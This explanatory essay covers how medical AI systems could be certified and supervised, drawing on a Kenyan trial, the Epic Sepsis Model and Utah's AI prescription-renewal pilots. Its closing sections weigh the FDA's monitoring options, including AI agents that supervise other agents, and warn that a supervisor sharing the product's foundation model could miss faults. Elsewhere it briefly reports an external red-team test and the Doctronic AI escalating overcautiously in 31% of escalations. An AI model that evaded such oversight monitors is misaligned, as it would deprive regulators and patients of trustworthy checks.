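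The trial could also have missed real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and, with AI Consult checking her work, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day. A child with an undiagnosed heart defect might seem well for months, so a 14-day measure could easily miss such a case. Deaths and admissions are more meaningful outcomes, but Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

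A certifier asks a slightly different question, because a system might deserve a certificate if it does no harm and saves time or money. The trial's results are compatible with at most about one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients, which is reassuring. Agweyu and colleagues are more cautious about rare harms because they did not design the trial to show that the tool was no worse than ordinary care.

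### Implementation centers and the Epic Sepsis Model

Few clinics could run studies like these, so Bressman and colleagues would place the AI "residency" in *implementation centers*, health systems with AI expertise and national accreditation for this role. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the AI committee at each hospital that later used the model would also track local quality measures and could switch the model off if its performance fell below a set threshold.

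If the work were concentrated in a few centres, each could train supervisors once and use them for many systems, much as a teaching hospital trains many residents. Each could also build the technical connections for shadow deployment and keep staff on hand to stop a faulty system. But the hospitals with the most AI expertise are mostly large academic ones, whose patients and record-keeping differ from those of a small clinic.

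The Epic Sepsis Model, which Bergman cites as a reason for local testing, shows how large the drop in performance can be. Epic supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, and its model scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in 2021 by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reported 0.63 in an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays.

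At the threshold the researchers tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which probably explains part of the gap. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise an alert after a doctor had already begun treating the infection.

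Hospitals could have discovered most of this without risk to patients by running the model on their own past records before switching it on. The same check is sensible for a certified chatbot, even one that has done well at an implementation center. A clinic with many elderly patients who speak little English has no reason to assume that results from a Boston teaching hospital apply to it. A few weeks of retrospective and shadow testing would reveal any large drop in performance, but not a small one.

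### Whether a human should review every decision

Supervised practice assumes that supervisors make care safer. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenge that assumption in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay in favour of autonomous AI. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* reproduces the essay's opening. The four argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. From a review of articles published since the start of 2024, they conclude that AI alone will soon do these tasks better than physicians, including physicians who use AI.

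Their case against human review is partly arithmetic. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overrides a share *w* of the AI's right decisions, then

errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

For a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right decisions, the results are:

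| AI's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

The reviewer helps when the AI is wrong in one case in ten but does net harm when it is wrong in one in 100. The reasoning is sound, but it gives every error equal weight. A reviewer who often swaps one suitable drug for another does little harm, and may be well worth having if they also catch the occasional fatal dose. Whether review helps with a particular task therefore depends on three rates and on the severity of the errors, which hardly anyone has measured in ordinary care.

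The Kenyan trial provides some of the best evidence on how clinicians treat an AI's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given a red alert. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

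This supports the concern that clinicians disregard good advice, and it may help explain why AI Consult had no clear effect on treatment failure. It is weaker evidence for removing clinicians. In Kenya the AI was checking the officers, not the other way round, and experts reading a record afterwards may not know that a patient couldn't afford the recommended drug. The AI's advice was also unsafe or inappropriate in about 4% of these cases, which is too often to leave it unchecked.

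Reviewers can also trust a system too much. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human specialist. That is sensible when the advice is good, but it suggests that telling doctors the advice comes from an AI won't by itself make them look harder for mistakes.

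Fatigue and lack of time make this worse. AMIE's supervisors said that they mostly watched because the conversations rarely required their help, and people find it hard to stay alert when they almost never have to step in. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, treating clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. If those clinicians had been the only safeguard, nobody would have checked AMIE's work in those cases before the patient arrived.

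Doctors' organisations mostly rejected the essay's conclusion. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Eric Topol objected that the studies the essay cites weren't based on real-world medicine, so its main claim "remains unproven". Ranji also wanted comparisons that measure patients' health and experience. The physician Vinay Prasad was more sympathetic, and thought it entirely possible that AI alone would make some decisions better than a doctor using AI.

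Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He blames this on the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules. The medical reference service epocrates notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Two of his co-authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company.

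Emanuel and colleagues are right that adding a human doesn't automatically make a decision safer. Their evidence doesn't yet justify removing reviewers in general, but it is a good reason to measure what reviewers contribute to each task. If doctors reviewing the blood-pressure agent's routine renewals caused more errors than they fixed, it would be hard to justify keeping them in that role, though they might still be essential for dose changes.

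### Learning from unreliable supervisors

The rate at which supervisors approve the system's decisions is the easiest thing to measure in a supervised stage, but it is a poor guide to safety. If the blood-pressure agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and its supervisors catch all of them and overrule nothing else, they approve 95% of its work. If they catch only 20, the approval rate rises to 98% because the 30 mistakes they missed count as approved.

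Certifiers can correct for this by planting errors, just as examiners can plant them to check their graders. Nica and colleagues suggest testing whether doctors notice a serious error planted in an AI recommendation. A supervised stage could mix similar simulated cases into the supervisors' queue without affecting real patients. The share of planted errors that supervisors catch indicates how many real errors they are missing, though the estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot.

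Another method needs no planted errors. Two supervisors review the same decisions separately, and the overlap between the errors they find shows how many both have probably missed. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 25, and 15 of these are the same, the estimated total is

30 × 25 ÷ 15 = 50

Together the two reviewers have found 40 different errors, so about ten remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, but two doctors with similar training will often overlook the same subtle ones. Pairing a doctor with a pharmacist should reduce the problem.

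Supervisors could record their own decisions in a random sample of cases before seeing the agent's, to show whether they defer to it. If they then change a decision, an independent panel can judge whether the change was an improvement. This gives separate estimates of how often supervisors correct the agent and how often they turn a right decision into a wrong one. The argument about human review depends on both rates. A sample is preferable to every case because this process takes longer than ordinary review.

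Once the agent has a good record on a low-risk task, the certifier could randomise the supervision. Clinicians would approve half of the agent's prescription renewals before the pharmacy received them and check the other half later the same day. If serious errors were no more common in the second group, the certifier could let the agent do that task with less supervision. The comparison would also directly test Emanuel's claim.

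Some results don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, such as later blood-pressure readings, potassium tests and emergency department visits among the agent's patients. These are more common than deaths, so a pilot of ordinary size can measure them. They also offer the best chance of exposing a mistake that the agent, its supervisors and the expert panel all share, but only if the harm appears before data collection ends.

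## Utah's staged prescribing pilots

In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system, a chatbot from the telehealth company Doctronic, has a simpler job than the blood-pressure agent because it can renew a drug but can't change the dose. Doctors check all of its decisions at first and are due to check fewer as its record grows.

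### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, within the state's Department of Commerce. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The office uses these trials to learn whether the rule should change.

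The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For 12 months, the division will not act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, when its AI renews a prescription. The division also will not enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. The office says a licensed doctor remains responsible for every prescription, but the division has agreed not to use one of its main ways of holding that doctor to account.

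The waiver does not change federal law or patients' right to sue. It ends if Doctronic breaks the agreement, and the office or the company can end it at any time. The state says it is not endorsing the product, but Eric Bressman calls the arrangement effectively a medical licence in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. That fairly describes its effect once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, though a licensed doctor has far more protection against losing permission to work.

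To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. The chatbot then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

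### The drug list

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, and excludes controlled substances. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the list also leaves out injectables and drugs for attention-deficit disorder. The office has since cut the list to 190 by removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital.

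Some of these renewals are harder than they look. For example, lisinopril and spironolactone are both on the list, and taking them together can raise potassium too far. Surescripts would probably show that a patient takes both, but it can't be relied on for her latest potassium result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record before renewing anything, according to its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It decided against this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot could help most. It also noted that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

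The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. Officials argued that a stricter rule would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is hard to accept because, in the same memorandum, they propose that patients have current laboratory results on file before Doctronic renews apixaban, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test. They also concede that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot mainly treats.

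The proposed safeguards for individual drugs are more convincing. Before renewing a blood thinner, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and newly started painkillers, and would refer any "yes" to a doctor. The patient would get 30 days' supply at first, see a doctor after about three months, and then have a doctor's review twice a year. The chatbot could not renew short courses of prednisone, a steroid.

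### The three phases

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three steps:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of the first phase differ because the state changed the rule. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, whereas the original agreement was based on the number of patients. The office says the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program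 in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. Under the agreement, however, doctors must review every case in that phase, and sampling begins only in the third.

Counting by drug group is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would show little about blood thinners. How much it helps depends on how the drugs are grouped. If the office uses the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have to approve 2,250 prescriptions in advance before every class has left advance review. But the class for inflammation and pain contains asthma inhalers, ibuprofen and prednisone, so 250 straightforward inhaler renewals could end advance review for long-term prednisone too.

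The agreement names the measures for each phase but gives no pass marks. The first phase measures how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. A high approval rate isn't evidence of safety, though it is good for business and convenient for patients. In the third phase, a harmful renewal would have at most a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the monthly sample, so the office would depend heavily on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

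The evidence before launch was also thin. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care also differs from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years, where the main risk is that the patient's condition has changed unnoticed.

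### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The last column below therefore applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
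|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| AI escalated the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor found the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Doctor found it overcautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

In the 65 cases where the first doctor didn't agree, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases and judged that about 43 of the renewals were appropriate as they stood.

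This second review could only raise the agreement figure, because nobody reviewed the 655 approved renewals again. If a second doctor had checked those too and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only 622 of the 720, or 86%. The 91% is therefore a better guide than the 97%. Even the 91% may be too high, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the company needs good results to advance.

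The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss that it had failed to ask a question, such as one about decongestants. An independent reviewer could find such gaps by phoning a random sample of patients and taking their histories again.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right comparison, but it requires two doctors to separately review the same random sample of cases, rather than a second doctor reviewing only disputed ones.

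The office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. This seems right, since a missed problem is usually worse than a delayed refill. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned version would then renew drugs in the kinds of cases that the earlier one had left to doctors, so those cases should go back to advance review.

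The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. An outside team that attacked the system to test it found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A doctor was approving every prescription renewal, so the lack of incidents mostly shows that the AI was safe under doctors' supervision.

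The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of the relevant measurements for later phases. The state plans to track costs, safety, and whether patients get refills on time and keep taking their medicine. Those results will matter more than agreement rates, since better adherence is the main reason for running the pilot.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

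On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a statement signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and interactions. Without this, they warned, patients might stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

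The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have acted in a public meeting. But they offered to share data on the pilot and consult the board on future proposals.

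The reply answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later phases, in which the AI's renewals would reach pharmacies before any doctor had seen them. The board described how doctors should handle refills, but the office's memorandum suggests that many are less careful than that.

The board's complaint about being left out is harder to dismiss. Clinical experts reviewed the drug list before launch and removed several medicines, but not flecainide. The office proposed removing it only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns in public. The Associated Press reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the programme. Outside medical reviewers can partly make up for the lack of doctors, but only if the office consults them early enough.

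The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also objected to the later phases, in which human review would become occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair to oppose renewals that a doctor doesn't review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is worsening. Any staged scheme eventually reduces review, as residency does, so these objections are strongest if the evidence at each step is too weak to justify moving to the next.

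In March, Stanford health law scholar Mello (2026) raised similar problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, criticising the limited evidence before launch and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. Mello also noted that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and that automatic renewal could reduce these visits. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician, in person or remotely. Still, Mello thought the access problems behind the pilot were real and that the pilot deserved careful analysis rather than dismissal.

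The state has since acted on several of these criticisms. Its office set up a joint working group with the board, which now discusses new proposals before approval, and started an independent review of Doctronic's data. It also moved to remove terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctronic nevertheless advertises that its AI has authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which patients could easily take to mean that no doctor checks its renewals now.

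### The pilots added since

The state has also approved Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its scope is narrower than Doctronic's and excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

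In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI runs the refill pilot, and Expect Fitness provides assessments and exercises for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

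The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the first in which AI issues a patient's initial prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Nolla's AI has to diagnose the problem as well as choose the drug, so it needs more clinical judgment than a renewal service does. But it can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and a poor choice usually does much less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. The system must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

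Nolla's safeguards are also stricter than Doctronic's were at launch. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly review after the fact only once doctors agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI has missed no mandatory stops across hundreds of cases. Later, doctors will audit at least 10% of cases each month. After a severe adverse event or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review.

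Legion has the highest published pass marks. Doctors must agree with its AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows up to four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows up to nine. Doctronic's 97% would meet Nolla's standard but not Legion's, and its 91% would meet neither.

These pass marks may be stricter than is useful. In Doctronic's results, about 6% of the AI's recommendations drew a request for more information that a second doctor thought unnecessary. With similar reviewers, a faultless system would score only about 94%. Legion's doctors may disagree less because they see a narrower range of drugs, but a pass mark above doctors' rate of agreement with each other mainly rewards lenient reviewers. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should now publish both how often doctors disagree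 with the AI and a measured rate of disagreement between doctors. It would be fairer to set each pass mark relative to the rate of disagreement between doctors.

### Which parts of certification Utah has

Measured against the proposals for staged certification, the pilots are strongest on supervised practice and scope:

| Element | Utah's pilots |
|---|---|
| Entry exam | No common exam, though the office tests a demonstration version |
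| Supervised practice | Doctors review every case at first and fewer later |
| Scope | The agreements name the permitted tasks and the drugs or treatments |
| Pass mark | Published for Legion and Nolla, absent from Doctronic's original agreement |
| Independent assessment | Added after Doctronic's launch |
| Local privileges | None |
| Renewal | A 12-month term, which the state may extend |

The companies are hard to compare because there is no common exam. Sertraline, a common antidepressant, is on Doctronic's list and belongs to a class of drugs that Legion also renews, but the two systems have not been given the same test and must meet different conditions to advance. Giving every applicant the same few hundred simulated renewals would be an inexpensive fix. The set could also include rare emergencies, such as swollen lips in a patient on lisinopril. The office already asks companies that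 use generative AI for their own test cases. Those would be a reasonable starting point, provided that doctors outside the companies wrote the final exam.

Independent assessment has improved most since January. Outside evaluators will run clinical and technical checks on new proposals before approval, and auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine anonymised records of the AI's decisions afterwards. Stevens (2026) reported the change in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The change addresses much of Mello's criticism, as long as the evaluators choose which cases to examine and can publish what they find.

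Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond it required a new decision by the state. The original agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, though the office now says it can grant two. A company must report on safety and benefits before it asks for more time, but this form of renewal doesn't include repeating a standard test.

These services have no equivalent of local privileges, because patients use them directly and no hospital committee decides what is suitable. The nearest substitute is the pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal and refer it to a Doctronic doctor. A pharmacist who only fills the prescription may well notice a dangerous combination of drugs, but is unlikely to know whether the patient mentioned chest pain to the chatbot or whether the chatbot asked about it.

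## Renewing, changing and withdrawing the certificate

A doctor's knowledge goes out of date slowly, so a board can wait years after she passes her exams before checking it again. A certified AI system, however, may stay the same for months and then change overnight in every clinic that uses it.

Hall Render lists the parts that can change: the underlying model, the prompts, how the system looks up information, the safety filters, the logic that connects these parts, and the user interface. The product's maker controls some of these changes, but Arnold & Porter note that the developer of the foundation model can make others. Performance can also drift while the software stays the same. If a new guideline lowers the target for blood pressure, the blood-pressure agent's old advice becomes wrong. If the company starts advertising in retirement homes, more of the agent's patients will have kidney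 disease than during its supervised period.

### When to test again

Certifiers could require a new test after a set time, after a change to the system, before it takes on new work, or after a serious incident. The licensing proposals rely mostly on time:

| Proposal | Interval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Every year | The developer reruns updated benchmarks and reports on clinical use |
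| Bergman and colleagues | One or two years | The licence runs out unless renewed |
| ALEC draft | Two years' provisional licence, with yearly reports | The state decides whether to grant a full licence |

The two years in the ALEC draft are a probation period, not an expiry date. A company can apply to end probation at any time. A company with a full licence from another state can usually skip it, unless that state protects patients materially less well or the company wants more autonomy than it has there. Full licensees still report every year, but they only have to show that the system meets the benchmarks set when it was licensed. Updating the benchmarks, as Bressman proposes, is better because an agent could otherwise pass the 2026 tests for years while ignoring a guideline from 2028.

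Renewing a certificate at fixed intervals is not enough for software, because the model can change between renewals. If a supplier releases a new model every four months and the product adopts each one, a one-year certificate covers three models. A yearly test is still useful for catching slow changes, such as new guidelines or a different mix of patients.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests *re-benchmarking* a changed system, which means repeating the entry tests and comparing the results with the original ones. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering controls ranging from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release. A predetermined change control plan could cover updates the maker can foresee. A new button might need only a note, while a new prompt could require repeating the safety tests. A new foundation model could require the whole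 exam, followed by a few weeks of shadow deployment.

The examiner should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old agent gets 2,690 of 3,000 cases right and the new one gets 2,700. That gain of 10 may come from fixing 50 errors and introducing 40 new ones. Doctors should read those 40 cases before anyone releases the update. If six of them involve patients whose airways are swelling, the old version is safer.

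A system's existing record is weaker evidence that it is ready for new work than it seems. The ALEC draft lets a company move from supervised to autonomous practice based on safety data from its provisional period. Clinicians could step in during that period, so the data may reflect their corrections as well as the system's own decisions. The data also don't show how the system would perform with any group of patients it has never treated.

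After an incident, the system's maker should retest it immediately. The ALEC draft requires companies to report near misses as well as harm, and counts a failure to escalate as an adverse event if it seriously endangered someone. According to RAPS, the FDA's outside advisers suggested in 2024 that companies periodically review chat transcripts, and that a central database collect errors. The database would be especially useful where several products share a foundation model. If one chatbot told a patient to take a dangerous double dose, the makers of the others could test the same conversation on their own products the next day.

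### Changes made by the model's supplier

A product's maker can't retest after an update it doesn't know about. Covington says the FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect such updates. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice and *version pinning*, an agreement that the supplier will keep serving one named version. Pinning only postpones the change, because suppliers eventually retire old models and makers then have to switch on the supplier's timetable.

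In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA rerunning a fixed test every night to look for unexpected changes. At the prices Vals AI listed for a small model, 2,000 questions a night would cost about $1,500 a year. The alarm has to be strict, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each night would produce about 18 a year, while a 0.1% chance would produce about one every three years. Since the supplier would see the questions every night, the test could detect changes but would be poor evidence of competence.

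The FDA's other idea is a *master file*, a voluntary file of confidential information about a foundation model. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares it to the files that makers of gelatin capsules send the FDA, which let the agency assess a drug without the drug company learning how its capsule is made. Hall Render says the file could include the source of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any device use.

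Developers therefore have little to gain. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", in a passage quoted by Innolitics. For a company that sells one model to banks, schools and software firms, medical devices may be a small market. Promising notice of updates could slow releases for all those customers, and a written list of known failures could be awkward in a lawsuit. Innolitics thinks a file might attract device makers by making their products easier to clear. That could persuade a smaller developer. The FDA could create a stronger incentive by asking for more testing when a device uses a model without a file, so that device makers would press their suppliers to provide one.

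### The FDA's monitoring options

Besides re-benchmarking, the FDA is considering two ways to monitor a product in use. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, or the company could watch its data for signs of drift.

Re-benchmarking is quick and uses the same pass marks as the original exam, so it is good at detecting changes in the software. It can't detect changes in real patients, because the test patients stay the same. Clinicians' review can detect those changes, but it is slow and expensive.

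Drift detection uses figures the company already has, such as patients' ages, the drugs they take, and how often the system escalates. In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI escalated 28% of requests. If that fell to 20% over the next 1,000 requests, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop. But the company would still need clinicians to find out whether the AI had become less overcautious or had begun to miss emergencies.

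Existing rules may not require any of this. Lenz explains that the FDA's quality rules require a released product to be verified again when its design changes, but a generative product can get worse without a design change. She thinks the rules may need updating.

Patients, device companies and hospitals also disagree about how much monitoring to require. When the FDA asked about AI devices in general in 2025, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new universal requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association warned that monitoring low-risk tools could divert attention from those used in diagnosis and treatment, the trade magazine 24x7 reports. The hospitals have a point, since doctors who check appointment reminders have less time to check prescriptions.

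### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose the blood-pressure agent makes a serious error in 1% of its decisions, and something then doubles the rate to 2%. Doctors review 100 randomly chosen decisions a month. The number they need to review is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, which limits the chance of a false alarm to about one in 20, and the 0.84 again stands for an 80% chance, here of detecting the change. The answer is about 790 cases, or eight months. The doctors would expect about eight errors in those cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

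If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, it will make 800 extra serious errors in those eight months, and there is a one-in-five chance that the doctors will not have raised the alarm by then.

Several things would shorten the wait, and careless reviewing would lengthen it:

| Method | Cases to review | Months at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 790 | 8 |
| Accept a 10% chance of a false alarm | 600 | 6 |
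| Check the running total after every case | 490 on average | 5 |
| Look only for a tripling, from 1% to 3% | 240 | 2–3 |
| Review the riskiest fifth of cases, if they contain 80% of errors | 190 | 2 |
| Standard test, but doctors miss one error in five | 990 | 10 |

The third method is a *sequential test*, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. The average in the table applies if the error rate has doubled. Doctors can't get the same benefit by repeating the standard test each month, because each repeat adds to the chance of a false alarm.

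Reviewing the riskiest cases saves the most time, but a new fault may appear among patients nobody considered risky. Some reviews should therefore remain random.

The simplest remedy is to review more cases. The number needed hardly depends on how many patients the system treats, so a widely used product can detect a problem much faster while reviewing only a small share of its cases. A service that makes a million decisions a month could review 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, and would usually notice the doubling within a month. In the last phase of Doctronic's original agreement, doctors check 5–10% of renewals. At 1,000 renewals a month, that is 50 to 100 cases a month, and detecting the doubling would take eight to 16 months. Certifiers should therefore set a minimum number of reviews instead of a percentage.

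### AI agents that supervise other agents

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A supervisory agent reads another system's conversations and flags those that look unsafe, so it can check every case rather than a sample.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, launched a programme called ADVOCATE in January 2026. It aims to produce an agent that helps people manage heart disease between appointments, and a separate one that monitors clinical agents for unsafe or declining performance.

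Suppose a supervisory agent catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 3% of sound decisions. In 10,000 decisions with 100 serious errors, it flags 377, including 80 of the errors. A doctor who read 377 random decisions would expect to find about four serious errors. The agent could also reveal drift quickly. If serious errors doubled, the share of decisions flagged would rise from 3.8% to 4.5%, and a company could detect that after about 4,000 decisions. At 10,000 decisions a month, that takes less than two weeks instead of eight months.

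The estimate depends on the supervisory agent staying the same. If it merely started wrongly flagging 3.8% of sound decisions instead of 3%, the total would rise by as much. If it flagged decisions less readily, it could hide a real increase in errors. A supervisory agent built on the same foundation model as the product is especially risky, since one update could both create a fault in the product and stop the supervisor from detecting it.

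Hall Render reports that the FDA recognises that these supervisory agents would also need evaluation. Doctors could measure the agents' catch and false-flag rates as they would for an AI grader, but would have to repeat the measurement after every update. That is still much less work than reading enough ordinary cases to find drift within two weeks.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

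The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative product in return for stronger monitoring after release. Innolitics, which builds testing systems and could benefit from the change, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study done months before launch tests only one version of the product on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring, it says, covers the versions and patients that matter, and the company can pay for it out of sales.

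The argument is strongest for rare errors. If a system makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a 3,000-case study has only a 26% chance of including it. But routine monitoring may do little better, since doctors who review 100 cases a month would see that mistake about once every eight years. Patients and pharmacists are more likely to reveal it, provided they recognise the mistake and have somewhere to report it.

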